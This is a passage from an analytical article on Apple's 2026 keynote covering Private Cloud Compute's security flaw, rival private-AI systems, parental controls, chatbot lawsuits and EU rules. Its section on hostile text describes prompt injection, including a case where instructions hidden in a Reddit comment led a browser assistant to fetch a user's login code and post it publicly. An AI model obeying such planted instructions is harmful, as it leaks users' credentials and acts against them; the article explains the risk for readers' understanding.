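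Selmanaj used the planted files to redirect the server's activity records to a computer he controlled. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the records included which app had made a request, what kind of task it was, roughly how long the prompt was and how quickly the server answered. The article doesn't list users' text or pictures among the exposed data. But Apple's own code marked some of the exposed information as unsuitable for public logs, and knowing that someone sent a very long request from a health app, for example, could reveal something about them.

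The more worrying discovery was that the attestation fingerprint covered the server's software but not the planted files, which could change how that software behaved. Apple's guarantee depended on the phone being able to detect tampering, but a tampered server would have looked identical to a clean one, and the phone would have sent its request as usual.

Selmanaj worked only on a simulated server, and nobody has reported an attack on a real one. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public register of security vulnerabilities, an attacker would have needed "a privileged network position", which an ordinary criminal doesn't have. The flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 for severity. Apple had fixed it by May, before the keynote, and Selmanaj published his account at the end of July. Amir (2026) confirms the payment in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private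 Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. It equals the maximum Apple offered in 2024 for reaching request data from that kind of position.

The case mostly supported Federighi's claim that outsiders could check Apple's work. Selmanaj, an outsider, did so using software of a kind that most AI companies don't release. OpenAI's customers, for example, can't download its servers' software and search it for an empty function. But "verify this promise" suggests that experts will confirm the system works as promised, and Selmanaj found that in one respect it didn't. Allowing inspection makes it more likely that someone will find a mistake, but it doesn't show how many others there are.

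### Google's and Meta's private systems

Apple is no longer the only company that does this. In April 2025, Meta described a similar system, Private Processing, which lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages without letting Meta read them. Meta (2025) set out requirements similar to Apple's. No one else, including Meta, can see the data, any attempt to weaken that protection must either stop the system or become public, and researchers must be able to check the system. As on Apple's servers, a relay run by another company hides who is asking. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the relay belongs to Fastly, and Cloudflare keeps the public record of the software. This is arguably a better way to keep the record than Apple's, because Meta doesn't keep its own.

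Meta also hired two security firms to look for flaws and let them publish what they found. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists eight of the firm's findings as high severity. One finding was that attestation couldn't guarantee that a server's proof was fresh. Meta fixed all eight high-severity flaws before launch. Apple gave outside auditors early access to its system in 2024, but the audit reports on its website cover the preparation of servers and contain no comparable list of software flaws.

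Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws a lesson from this work that also applies to Apple: secure hardware is no "silver bullet", because anything that enters the server without being measured can become a way in. Selmanaj's planted files were an example of this, on a system its makers had designed with great care.

By 2026 Meta was using the technology for private conversations with its AI as well as for WhatsApp summaries. According to *The Day the Provider*, the protected server deletes each request from its memory after answering and writes nothing to disk. Apple makes a similar promise for Siri AI. Meta's ordinary chatbot, by contrast, uses people's conversations to choose their advertisements.

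Google announced its version, *Private AI Compute*, in November 2025. The company says that nobody but the user can access their personal data, "not even Google". The system's processors encrypt each virtual machine's memory, and Google's own AI chips do most of the computing (InfoQ, 2025; SiliconANGLE, 2025). The first features to use it included Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel phones, and summaries in the phones' Recorder app, according to TechInformed.

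In September 2026, Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026). It also announced plans for its protected servers to remember a person's earlier requests, in encrypted storage that only the person's own devices can unlock. Someone could then look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and bring them up later on a laptop. Apple hadn't offered this in the same form, but it gets a similar result from the Siri conversations it saves in iCloud.

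This weakens the contrast Federighi drew in the keynote. Google and Meta keep people's chats by default, but before he spoke both had also built systems that don't. Apple still has an advantage because it sends all of its AI models' server requests through Private Cloud Compute, while Google and Meta use their private systems for particular features. Apple's lead in outside checking has shrunk since 2024.

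### Hostile text in emails and web pages

Every protection described so far is meant to keep data from the people who run the servers. A server can run the exact software Apple published, delete the request on time, and still return an answer that harms the user because somebody has tricked the AI model.

The usual trick is called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. If someone asks an assistant to summarize an email that contains other instructions, the assistant may follow them. An attacker can do this by sending an email or posting a comment, without breaking any encryption.

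Prompt injection was a known problem by the time of the keynote. In August 2025 the browser company Brave, a competitor of Perplexity, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet browser fetch a login code from the user's email and post it publicly. The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, has argued that the danger is greatest when an assistant can read private data, is exposed to text from strangers, and can send information out. Siri AI can search a user's messages, read web pages and write to the user's friends.

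Apple's boldest feature of this kind replaces weak or compromised passwords. Beth Dakin said that with one tap, Apple Intelligence can go to each website where a person has such a password, sign in and change it. She described the software as "securely navigating" the sites. It has to read their pages to find the right boxes and buttons, and strangers may have written some of what it reads.

Apple didn't say which model does this work. But it describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro as its model for tasks that involve operating other software, so some of it may run in Google's data centres. If so, the protections there would help keep Google from seeing what happened, but they wouldn't stop a misleading page from sending the assistant to the wrong place.

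The main danger is that text on one site might lead the assistant to do something on another site, or to change a different setting, such as the account's recovery email address. A dishonest site gains little by tricking the assistant into revealing the user's password for that site, because it already receives that password at every login. A careful design would give the assistant one site's password at a time and let it do nothing on that site except change the password. Apple may well have done this, since the feature works only for what Dakin called "eligible accounts", but she didn't explain what makes an account eligible.

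Apple's stated safeguards are mostly the general ones that also cover Image Playground, such as filters and testers who try to get around them. Apple presents these mainly as ways to handle sensitive content. Prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions meant to manipulate the assistant, is a different problem, and nobody mentioned it in the keynote.

Asking the user first is another safeguard. It worked well in Titi's demonstration, where he read the message before it went to his friends, but it is harder to apply to passwords. Dakin offered "peace of mind without the hassle", and a user who has to watch the assistant go through 30 websites might as well change the passwords by hand.

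The feature could still make most people safer, and a sensible person might accept the risk. Criminals routinely try leaked passwords on other sites, and many people never change theirs, whereas an attack on Apple's password tool is so far only a possibility. But OpenAI was more open about the risk than Apple when it released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

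## Child safety: what Apple announced and what it leaves to others

Apple presented its child-safety features separately from its criticism of AI companies. Sumbul Ahmad Desai, Raja Bose and Ann Thai described them before Federighi turned to AI, and they mentioned AI only once. According to Apple's transcript, Thai included AI among the things people can do in apps, which she said now feel "almost limitless, from more ways to connect with others to AI and immersive gaming". She added that developers play an important role in making all this suitable for children.

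Journalists connected the parental controls to Apple's rivals. NPR introduced the controls with the words "Beyond AI", but then turned immediately to lawsuits over harm to minors, some of them about chatbots. The Miami Herald reported that Apple had "tried to set itself apart" from competitors by emphasizing privacy and child safety. However, iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27* (2026) called the controls a "non-AI-related initiative", which is closer to how Apple presented them.

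Apple's parental controls do less about AI than the keynote suggested. Federighi closed the children's segment by promising "a safe and trusted platform for kids", and three sentences later he accused other companies of racing ahead without clear regard for people, which made it easy to connect the two. The controls let parents decide which apps and websites a child can open and for how long, but they have little effect on what a chatbot then tells the child.

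### A ten-year-old's first iPhone

When parents give a ten-year-old an iPhone, they start by creating a Child Account in their family group. The phone then blocks adult websites, allows only media suitable for the child's age and restricts what the child can get from the App Store. Child-appropriate settings apply even if the parents don't finish the setup, as Apple (2025) explained when it simplified the process.

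Next they choose her apps. They can allow a few essential ones, accept a recommended set, or pick every app themselves. Bose advised starting with little and adding more as the child becomes ready.

A week later, Nora wants a game her friend plays. Under Ask to Buy, she can't download it until a parent agrees, even if it's free. Her parents get the request in Messages, along with some information about the app.

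The new Ask to Browse feature does the same for websites. Nora has to ask before she visits a site for the first time, and her parents can look at it before they approve it. They can also make her ask before she contacts anyone new. She might begin with her immediate family, then add her grandparents, and later a classmate.

Another feature, Communication Safety, blurs a photo or video and warns Nora if she receives or tries to send one that seems to contain nudity. It also works during live FaceTime video calls. In iOS 27 the phone also intervenes before she sees gore or violence. The Next Web's *Apple previews its biggest parental controls update in years* (2026) explains that the feature uses machine learning on the device, so the pictures don't have to go to a server for checking. Machine learning is a form of AI, though nobody in the segment described the feature that way.

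Time Allowances limit how long Nora can spend each day on entertainment, games and social media, separately or together. Apple suggests a starting limit based on the child's age. In June, Apple's *Child Safety* website showed an example of two and a half hours for all three, while BGR's guide to the iOS 27 parental controls gave a recommended maximum of three hours. Thai said that experts recommend no social media before the age of 13.

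Nora's parents can also set a schedule that allows only her school apps during lessons and gives her extra time for a film on Saturday. The redesigned Screen Time settings show them how she has used the phone and let them pause the phone with a tap.

Apple developed its suggested limits with child-development experts, including the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American paediatricians. But the AAP no longer recommends a single number of hours for all school-age children, because it found too little evidence for one. Apple's figure is a useful starting point for parents who need one, but it is not a proven safe limit.

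### What is on by default

Nora gets most of this automatically because she is under 13. Her 15-year-old brother would get much less. The table shows the usual US rules, taken from the keynote and Apple's press release and *iPhone User Guide*.

| Control | Under 13 | 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Child Account | Required | Optional |
| Limits on adult websites | On | On |
| Communication Safety | On | On |
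| Ask to Buy | On | Off, but parents can turn it on |
| Ask to Browse | On | Off, but parents can turn it on |
| Approval of new contacts | Parents choose | Parents choose |
| Time Allowances and schedules | Parents set them | Parents set them |

Children can have an ordinary account from age 13 in most countries, according to Apple, but the Malaysian edition of its press release (Apple, 2026) gives the age as 16.

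### How an app learns a child's age

Nora's parents control whether she can open a video app, but not which videos it shows her. The app needs some idea of her age to choose suitable ones. It could ask for her date of birth, but she might lie, and if she told the truth, the company would have one more piece of personal information about a child.

Apple's Declared Age Range API lets an app request a user's age range from the phone. The developer chooses the ages that matter to the app, such as 13 and 16. The app could then turn off comments for a child under 13 and leave them on for one aged 13 to 15, without learning either child's birthday. Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025) says that parents control what information the phone shares.

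"Declared" means that the phone passes on the age somebody typed in when they created the account, which nobody necessarily checked. If Nora's parents entered the wrong year, every app that relies on the tool will get the wrong answer.

The checks can also go wrong for adults. In *ChatGPT via Apple Intelligence not recognizing my age* (2025), a discussion on Apple's user forum, one person described being unable to use Visual Intelligence because of the iPhone's requirement that users be at least 13, even though both of their accounts had the correct age. The problem went away after they set the phone to always share their age group with apps. This is only one report, but it suggests that adults who decline to share their age can lose some features.

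### Parents, developers and Apple

Desai explained Apple's approach at the start of the segment, saying that "every child is unique" and that parents can best judge what suits their own family. At the end, Thai said that many apps already shield children from unsuitable content and that Apple believes every app has the same responsibility. Apple gives developers tools to detect nudity and violence and to send requests about new contacts to a parent, but Thai didn't say that apps had to use any of them.

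This division of labour makes a lot of sense. Some ten-year-olds are ready for things that would upset others, and Apple can't tell which children are ready. Apple also doesn't know what happens in every conversation in every app, and few people would want it to.

Apple also objects on privacy grounds to checking everyone's age in the App Store, as some lawmakers want. Its 2025 paper compared the store to a shopping mall, where a shop that sells alcohol checks its customers' ages but nobody has to show identification to reach the food court. MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls Child Account Setup and Adds New Age Assurance Features* (2025) described the age-range tool as partly an attempt to prevent such laws.

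The comparison is good, but Apple is an unusual landlord. It reviews every app before release, approves its age rating, and takes up to 30 per cent of many digital purchases made in apps. Apple therefore usually earns money when a teenager subscribes to a chatbot through its iPhone app. Kaspersky's *Do Apple’s new child safety initiatives do the job?* complained in 2025 that the technology giants were shifting responsibility to one another, with Meta wanting the app stores to check ages and Apple wanting the apps to do it.

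In 2014 Apple agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases that children had made in apps without their parents' consent. It introduced Ask to Buy later that year. Ask to Buy must cost Apple some sales, yet Apple turns it on by default for the children least able to judge what they are buying.

Apple can't always leave the choice to parents. Because of a Texas law, Ask to Buy and some Screen Time features are on for everyone under 18 with a new account in the state, and Apple tells parents there that they can't turn them off.

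These controls also don't distinguish Apple from Google, its largest rival in phones. PhoneArena pointed out that Android families had had most of them for years. Google's Family Link, which dates from 2017, lets parents approve apps and websites and set time limits.

### Whether parents use the controls, and whether they work

Many parents do not use such controls. In a 2025 survey for the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit that technology companies help to fund, 47 per cent of parents said they used them on their child's smartphone. Far fewer parents use the controls inside individual apps. Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used its family tools, when the app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States.

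Apple's defaults are a sensible response to this, since they protect Nora even if her parents never open the settings. But they depend on the Child Account. In the FAQ on its *Child Safety* page, Apple warns that a child using a device signed in to someone else's account may not get the same safeguards. Many children first use the internet on a parent's old phone or iPad, which may still be signed in to the parent's account. In such a home, Thai and Bose's whole system could be off without anyone having chosen that.

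Children also look for ways round the controls. According to WhistleOut, Ask to Browse appears to cover only Safari, so parents need to limit other browsers separately. Nora can't download another browser without permission, but her brother may be able to. Apple advises parents to set a Screen Time passcode that the child doesn't know. Apple also notifies parents when someone enters the passcode on the child's device, which iDrop News describes as a deterrent to children who guess the code or watch a parent type it.

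Sometimes the fault is Apple's. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that limits parents had set in Screen Time kept resetting themselves, and Apple admitted the problem. The next year the newspaper reported that children could get past Safari's restrictions by typing a certain string into the address bar. Researchers had first told Apple about the flaw three years earlier.

The research on whether controls protect children is not very encouraging. In a 2018 study using data on nearly 19,000 young people in Europe, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use an internet filter to keep one young person from seeing sexual material. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone reviewed 40 studies of parental controls more generally in 2023. Some studies found benefits, some found no effect, and others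 found harm, such as more conflict at home.

These studies don't settle how well Apple's Ask to Browse will work. Families who install filters differ from those who don't, which makes it hard to tell what the filters themselves achieved. Ask to Browse also works differently from most filters, which try to recognize bad websites and miss some of them. It blocks every new site until a parent approves it, so it should let much less through. But a child researching volcanoes for school might send a parent a dozen requests in an hour, and a tired parent may start approving them without looking, or turn the feature off.

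Apple delivered what it had announced. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) lists the new setup, Ask to Browse, the checks for gore, Time Allowances, schedules and the redesigned Screen Time, all released with iOS 27 on 14 September. Qureshi (2026), in *iOS 27 Introduces Major Updates to Parental Controls*, covered them that day as a major update. Given Screen Time's record, though, parents would do well to check from time to time that the limits work on their child's phone.

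Before the release, The Next Web identified gaps in Communication Safety, which warns rather than blocks in some situations and doesn't cover every way of sharing an image. For instance, a picture that arrives in another company's app gets the same check only if that company has built it in.

Child-safety groups have also criticized the age ratings on which Apple's restrictions rely. In December 2024 two American campaign groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, published a review of about 800 apps rated as suitable for children in Apple's store. They found worrying content or features in more than 200. Apple has since divided the ratings for teenagers more finely, adding 13+, 16+ and 18+. Developers themselves still answer the questions that determine an app's rating, but Apple now asks them to take any chatbot in the app into account.

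### Chatbots and the limits of approving apps

In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they used one every day. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 59 per cent, followed by Gemini at 23 per cent.

Companions, chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or fictional character, are a narrower and more worrying category. 9to5Mac quotes a senator who claimed, when announcing a bill to ban them for minors, that more than 70 per cent of American children use "these AI products". The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, which found that 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and 52 per cent used one regularly. The survey didn't cover younger children, and its definition of a companion was broad enough to include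 ChatGPT if a teenager used it for company.

Apple's controls work well against a companion app that Nora wants to download. Her parents will see the request and can refuse both the app and its website. But Pew and Common Sense Media found that chatbot use is common among teenagers, and the two features that let parents refuse are off by default from the age of 13. Her brother can download any app that his age restrictions allow without their parents hearing about it.

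Parents may also have approved a chatbot without noticing. Snapchat and Instagram both added AI when millions of teenagers already had the apps. A parent who had allowed Instagram didn't get a second request when Meta put a chatbot in it.

The suggested time limits may not cover chatbots either. Apple's three headline categories are entertainment, games and social media, but the App Store lists ChatGPT under productivity. Unless Apple counts it differently in Screen Time, a teenager who has used up the daily allowance on videos could keep talking to ChatGPT. Parents who notice this can still limit the app by name or leave it out of the schedule.

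Apple leaves child safety within a chatbot app to the developer. The phone can give the app the user's age range, such as 13 to 15, and can check pictures if the developer enables it. It doesn't check whether the chatbot is encouraging a lonely child to stop talking to their parents.

### How Siri AI treats children

Apple is a developer too, and by its own principle it should answer for what Siri AI tells a child. Siri didn't come up in the children's segment, and Rockwell and Titi demonstrated it only as adults using their own devices. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 lists the models, languages and regions that Siri AI requires, but no minimum age. In *Is there a way to get apple intelligence under 13?*, a forum thread from January 2025, one reply insisted that Apple Intelligence was unavailable to under-13s by design. The thread predates Siri AI by a year and a half, and customers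 answer each other's questions on that forum, so the reply isn't a reliable guide for parents.

Parents can restrict several of Apple's AI features. Apple explained in 2025 that Screen Time has separate switches for Writing Tools, image creation and the ChatGPT extension. The image creation switch is relevant now that Image Playground can make realistic pictures of people, including classmates. On a Mac, people can go back to the older assistant, which Apple calls Siri Classic.

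The rules for ChatGPT inside Siri are clearer. Users must be at least 13, or older in some countries, and Apple says that Siri AI sends nothing to ChatGPT unless the user asks it to. In the older Siri, users could turn off confirmation for these requests. Common Sense Media had listed that confirmation step among the settings available to parents, and a child can no longer turn it off in Siri AI.

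If a teenager uses ChatGPT through Siri without signing in, OpenAI receives nothing tied to an Apple account and must not store the conversation. This protects the teenager's privacy, but it also means OpenAI can't notice if the same person has been asking about self-harm all week. OpenAI's parental controls presumably don't apply either, because they belong to a ChatGPT account.

Gertrude's *How to Block Siri Internet Access on iPhone and iPad*, a guide from a company that sells parental controls, warned that web searches through the older Siri could get round a phone's other restrictions. A child who asked for pictures of goats got nine from the web, and could ask for other images in the same way. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, directs parents to Apple's instructions for restricting Siri's web searches.

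Siri AI makes this more important because it can read several web pages and write an answer from them. Nora needs permission to open a new site in Safari, but she may not need it to get the same information from Siri. Apple may apply her web restrictions to Siri's answers, but nobody in the keynote said whether it does. Parents who turn on Ask to Browse should check Siri's settings too.

A child's conversations may also be less protected from Apple itself. A reader commenting on a TidBITS article (2025) pointed to Apple's documentation, which said that Child Accounts couldn't use Advanced Data Protection, the setting that prevents Apple from reading iCloud backups. The reader's family had decided to give the children ordinary accounts instead, giving up the safety features for privacy. Apple has a reason for the rule, since a child who lost the recovery key would lose all their data. The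 reader suggested letting parents handle recovery, which seems a good idea.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta offer

Apple's rivals have done more to protect children in their conversations with chatbots, although often only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, ChatGPT gives the teenager less graphic and less romantic content. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT won't work and turn off its memory, voice or image generation. Parents can't read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and staff detect signs that the child is in serious danger.

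These controls have the same weakness as Apple's, because parents have to set them up. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it gives the teenage version to anyone it thinks may be under 18. Adults it misjudges can prove their age, for example with a selfie. This doesn't depend on parents, but it requires OpenAI to study how people behave.

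In 2025 Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, with extra filters and an option for parents to turn it off. Common Sense Media tested the versions for under-13s and teenagers that September and rated both "high risk". The group thought Google should have designed a product for children rather than adding safety features to one for adults.

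Meta had the most to fix because of its old guidelines on romantic conversations with children. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. In January 2026 it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, though teenagers could still use the ordinary Meta AI assistant. Character.AI, the best-known companion service, had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s two months earlier. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude.

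By June 2026, the companies Federighi was criticizing had more chatbot safety measures for children to show than Apple did, though they also had more to answer for. Siri had never had a romantic conversation with a 13-year-old, mainly because it could barely hold a conversation. Siri AI can, so Apple can no longer use that limitation as an excuse for doing less.

Some of its rivals' methods would be hard for Apple to copy. OpenAI can warn a parent about a child in danger because its systems examine the child's messages and can review earlier ones. Private Cloud Compute doesn't keep a child's requests, so it can't detect that the questions have become darker over a month.

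The phone could detect this from the conversation history in the Siri app. Communication Safety already checks a child's pictures on the device and intervenes without sending Apple the results. Apple could try something similar with a child's conversations, perhaps by suggesting a helpline or asking whether the child wants to talk to a parent. It would make mistakes, and some teenagers would hate it, especially those who turn to a chatbot because of problems at home. But Apple is better placed than any rival to build this without collecting the conversations, and it offered nothing like it in June.

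## Why Apple stressed security and child safety

At WWDC, an event for programmers, Apple devoted a segment to children before it turned to AI. It repeatedly mentioned privacy while presenting Siri AI, and on the same day it published a statement about the security risks of a European law. Nobody outside Apple knows how it chose these themes, but its past conduct suggests it had different reasons for each.

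Privacy suits Apple's business model, and the company was stressing it long before its AI was delayed. The laws and lawsuits Apple was facing seem to best explain the children's segment. Apple raised security mostly in its dispute with the European Union, where the policy it called safest also kept rival assistants out.

### Apple's stated reasons

Apple presented privacy as part of what makes AI helpful, because an assistant that uses people's messages and photos has to protect that data. In its main press release, Apple called the software behind Siri AI "uniquely designed to protect users' privacy". It said the parental controls let parents manage what their children see, whom they talk to and when they can use apps. In Europe, it warned that attackers could hijack AI assistants.

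Huxiu suggested a more practical reason for the emphasis on privacy. Once Apple had brought in another company's AI technology, it had to spend longer explaining Private Cloud Compute so that customers wouldn't think their data was going to that company. This is convincing, since reporters asked Federighi about that concern after the keynote.

All of these reasons could be sincere. They could also be true alongside more commercial ones, which Apple had no reason to mention.

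### Income from devices and services

Apple can keep less data than some of its rivals because it mainly sells devices and services. In the financial year to September 2025 it took in about $416 billion, half of it from iPhones and about a quarter from services such as the App Store and iCloud. Cook gave this explanation himself in a 2018 interview, saying that Apple could make a lot of money by treating its customers as the product but had "elected not to do that".

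Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, calls choices like this "strategy credits", meaning easy decisions that make a company look good compared with competitors who would have to give up much more.

The explanation fits Meta, which depends on advertising revenue. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because both were selling subscriptions long before OpenAI tested its first ad, yet both kept conversations by default. A company that charges its customers can operate without their data, but it may still want the data to improve its models. Apple stored transcripts from the older Siri for the same reason.

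Apple also earns a great deal from Google's advertising. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The payment, calculated as a share of what Google earns from ads beside Safari searches, equaled roughly a quarter of Apple's services revenue. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, banned exclusive deals of this kind but let Google keep paying. Apple therefore profits from data that Google collects about people's searches.

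None of this explains the children's segment. If anything, time limits and purchase approvals reduce what Apple earns from apps.

### A late start in AI

Dominic Preston argued in The Verge that Apple was late with AI and had turned the delay into a virtue. *Apple lays out its AI with a new Siri* (Davies, 2026), a Euronews article, similarly linked Apple's emphasis on privacy and everyday use to its effort to catch up with its rivals.

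The delay also held back a home display. In March, Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that Apple had planned to release the device in spring 2025 but postponed it because it depended on the new Siri. Apple then aimed for March 2026 and missed that date too. These delays gave Apple an obvious reason to talk about care instead of speed.

But Apple was talking about privacy long before it had a Siri delay to excuse. In 2016 Cook publicly refused to help the FBI break into an attacker's iPhone. In 2019 Apple promised on a huge advertisement in Las Vegas that what happened on your iPhone stayed there. And in June 2024, when Apple still expected to deliver the personal Siri, Federighi told the keynote audience that nobody should have to hand over the details of their life to be "warehoused and analyzed in someone's AI cloud".

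Preston could reply that Apple was also late in 2024, when ChatGPT was already 18 months old. Even so, his explanation fits Federighi's remark about companies "racing forward" better than it fits the remarks about privacy. Apple criticized how rivals handle data before it missed its own deadline, while its complaint about their speed seems newer.

Being late to AI explains even less about the children's segment, because Apple had offered Screen Time since 2018 and most of what it added in June had little to do with AI. At most, the segment let Apple show something finished before it reached the part that people doubted.

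### Families as customers

According to Huxiu, Apple included the children's segment because it wants to lock in whole families as well as individual users. Once a family has organized its life around Apple's software, switching to another brand of phone is harder.

The design of the controls supports this. Parents manage a Child Account from their own Apple devices, and Apple makes no Android app for doing so. If Nora's mother switched to an Android phone, she couldn't use it to approve Nora's new game. Google, by contrast, lets parents supervise a child's Android phone from an iPhone through Family Link.

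Federighi, who introduced the children's segment, had once thought about children's phones in just these terms. In a 2013 email about whether to bring iMessage, the iPhone's messaging service, to Android, he objected that this would remove an obstacle to "iPhone families giving their kids Android phones", according to documents from Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple. But he was discussing messaging rather than safety, and he wrote the email 13 years before the keynote.

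Almost any feature that people like makes them less willing to leave, so the benefit to Apple doesn't prove that it was the motive. Apple's behaviour in Texas also weakens Huxiu's explanation. A state law requires app stores to link every minor's account to a parent's, which would push more families into Apple's family groups. A company that mainly wanted to lock families in might have welcomed that. But Cook called the governor, Greg Abbott, to ask him to change or veto the bill, The Wall Street Journal reported.

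### Laws and lawsuits about children

Abbott signed the bill in May 2025. It was one of several state laws that make Apple and Google responsible for finding out how old their users are.

| State | Signed | What the law requires | Start date and what has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | March 2025 | App stores must check every user's age, link minors' accounts to a parent's, and get the parent's consent to downloads and purchases | As signed, most duties began on 6 May 2026, and families can sue from 31 December 2026 |
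| Texas | May 2025 | Much the same, with consent for each download or purchase | Due on 1 January 2026; a federal judge blocked it on 23 December 2025, and Texas appealed |
| Louisiana | June 2025 | Much the same | As signed, 1 July 2026 |
| California | October 2025 | Whoever makes the operating system must ask for the user's age at setup and give apps an age range, but doesn't have to check it | 1 January 2027 |

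The Texas judge, Robert Pitman, compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. Apple's 2025 paper made a very similar comparison, using a shopping mall. But Ask to Buy is compulsory for Texan teenagers on Apple's platform, which suggests that at least part of the act has taken effect after all.

Apple also lobbied in Washington. In December 2025 Cook met members of Congress to argue against a federal bill modelled on the state laws.

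The features Apple showed in June, together with Ask to Buy and the Declared Age Range tool, do much of what these laws require, except for proof of age, which Apple opposes. Apple may have wanted to show lawmakers that parents could get most of the protection without every adult having to show identification, but this is an inference. The timing adds little support for it, because Apple holds this conference every June.

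#### The suits against Apple

Two lawsuits accuse Apple of putting privacy ahead of children's safety. In August 2021, Apple announced a system for checking photos against known images of child sexual abuse as people uploaded them to iCloud. Security researchers warned that governments could make Apple scan for other content, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

In December 2024 a woman whose abuser had shared pictures of her as a small child sued Apple in a federal court in California. She sought compensation for a possible group of 2,680 victims, and her lawyers said the total could exceed $1.2 billion. West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case on 19 February 2026, seeking damages and an order requiring Apple to detect child abuse images. He pointed out that Apple reported 267 cases to the American clearing house for child abuse material in 2023, while Google reported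 about 1.47 million. No court is known to have ruled against Apple in either case.

Apple's reply to West Virginia's lawsuit is the best evidence for a connection between the suit and the keynote. Apple defended itself by pointing to its parental controls and Communication Safety, and less than four months later it announced on stage that it was extending Communication Safety to violence. Apple must have been working on the new version before the suit, but by June it had a legal reason to publicize it.

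Still, nothing in the keynote would satisfy the people suing Apple, who want it to find abuse images in iCloud. Communication Safety works on the child's own device and reports nothing to Apple.

#### The suits against chatbot companies

Apple's rivals were facing more alarming cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, seeking damages and changes to the product. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and with families in three other states on undisclosed terms.

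Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Besides damages, they asked the court to make the company check users' ages and have ChatGPT refuse to discuss methods of suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing among other things that Adam had broken its rules for using ChatGPT. By then, other plaintiffs had filed seven more suits claiming that the chatbot had contributed to deaths or mental breakdowns.

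In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. They included Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet, but not Apple, which had no such chatbot. By the June 2026 keynote Apple was about to release one that could hold long conversations, so it had good reason to establish itself as the careful company first.

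Legal and political pressure is the best-supported explanation for the children's segment. Apple has responded to pressure over children before. It introduced Ask to Buy in the same year that it settled with the Federal Trade Commission, and Screen Time five months after two large investors publicly urged it to study how phones affect children. But this pressure doesn't explain the emphasis on privacy in the AI segment, since West Virginia's complaint is that Apple cares too much about privacy.

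### Siri AI and the European Union

Europe is a useful test of Apple's motives because protecting users there meant not offering Siri AI on iPhones and iPads. To offer it, Apple would have had to let competitors build assistants with similar powers.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to open some of their functions to competitors. Under it, Apple must give other companies "free and effective interoperability" with the features that its iPhone and iPad software controls, according to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*. So if Siri AI can search a person's messages and operate their apps, ChatGPT or Claude must be able to do the same when the user wants it. Assistants may soon matter as much as app stores do now. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, describes them as becoming the central access point to people's digital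 lives.

#### What rival assistants would have gained

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) claimed that regulators wanted any AI system to have "nearly unlimited access" to a device, including to read and send messages, buy things, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing control. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told the French site Numerama that an outside company could read all your messages and delete your photos without your knowledge.

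The Commission, the EU's executive, has not published detailed requirements for assistants on the iPhone. But on 16 July it adopted a decision covering 11 features on Google's Android phones. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains the decision at length. The decision binds only Google, but it is the best available guide to what the Commission might want from Apple.

| What Siri AI can do on an iPhone | What Google must open to rival assistants on Android |
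|---|---|
| Start when someone says its name or holds a button | The spoken wake word and a long press on the home button |
| Search messages and other content through Spotlight | Data that apps keep on the phone, if the app and the user agree to share it |
| Use what is on the screen | The screen, camera and microphone, on the same terms of consent as Google's own services |
| Carry out actions inside apps | Actions that the app and the user have allowed, and the ability to operate apps in a separate virtual window |
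| Use Apple's on-device models | Google's on-device models, with equal performance |

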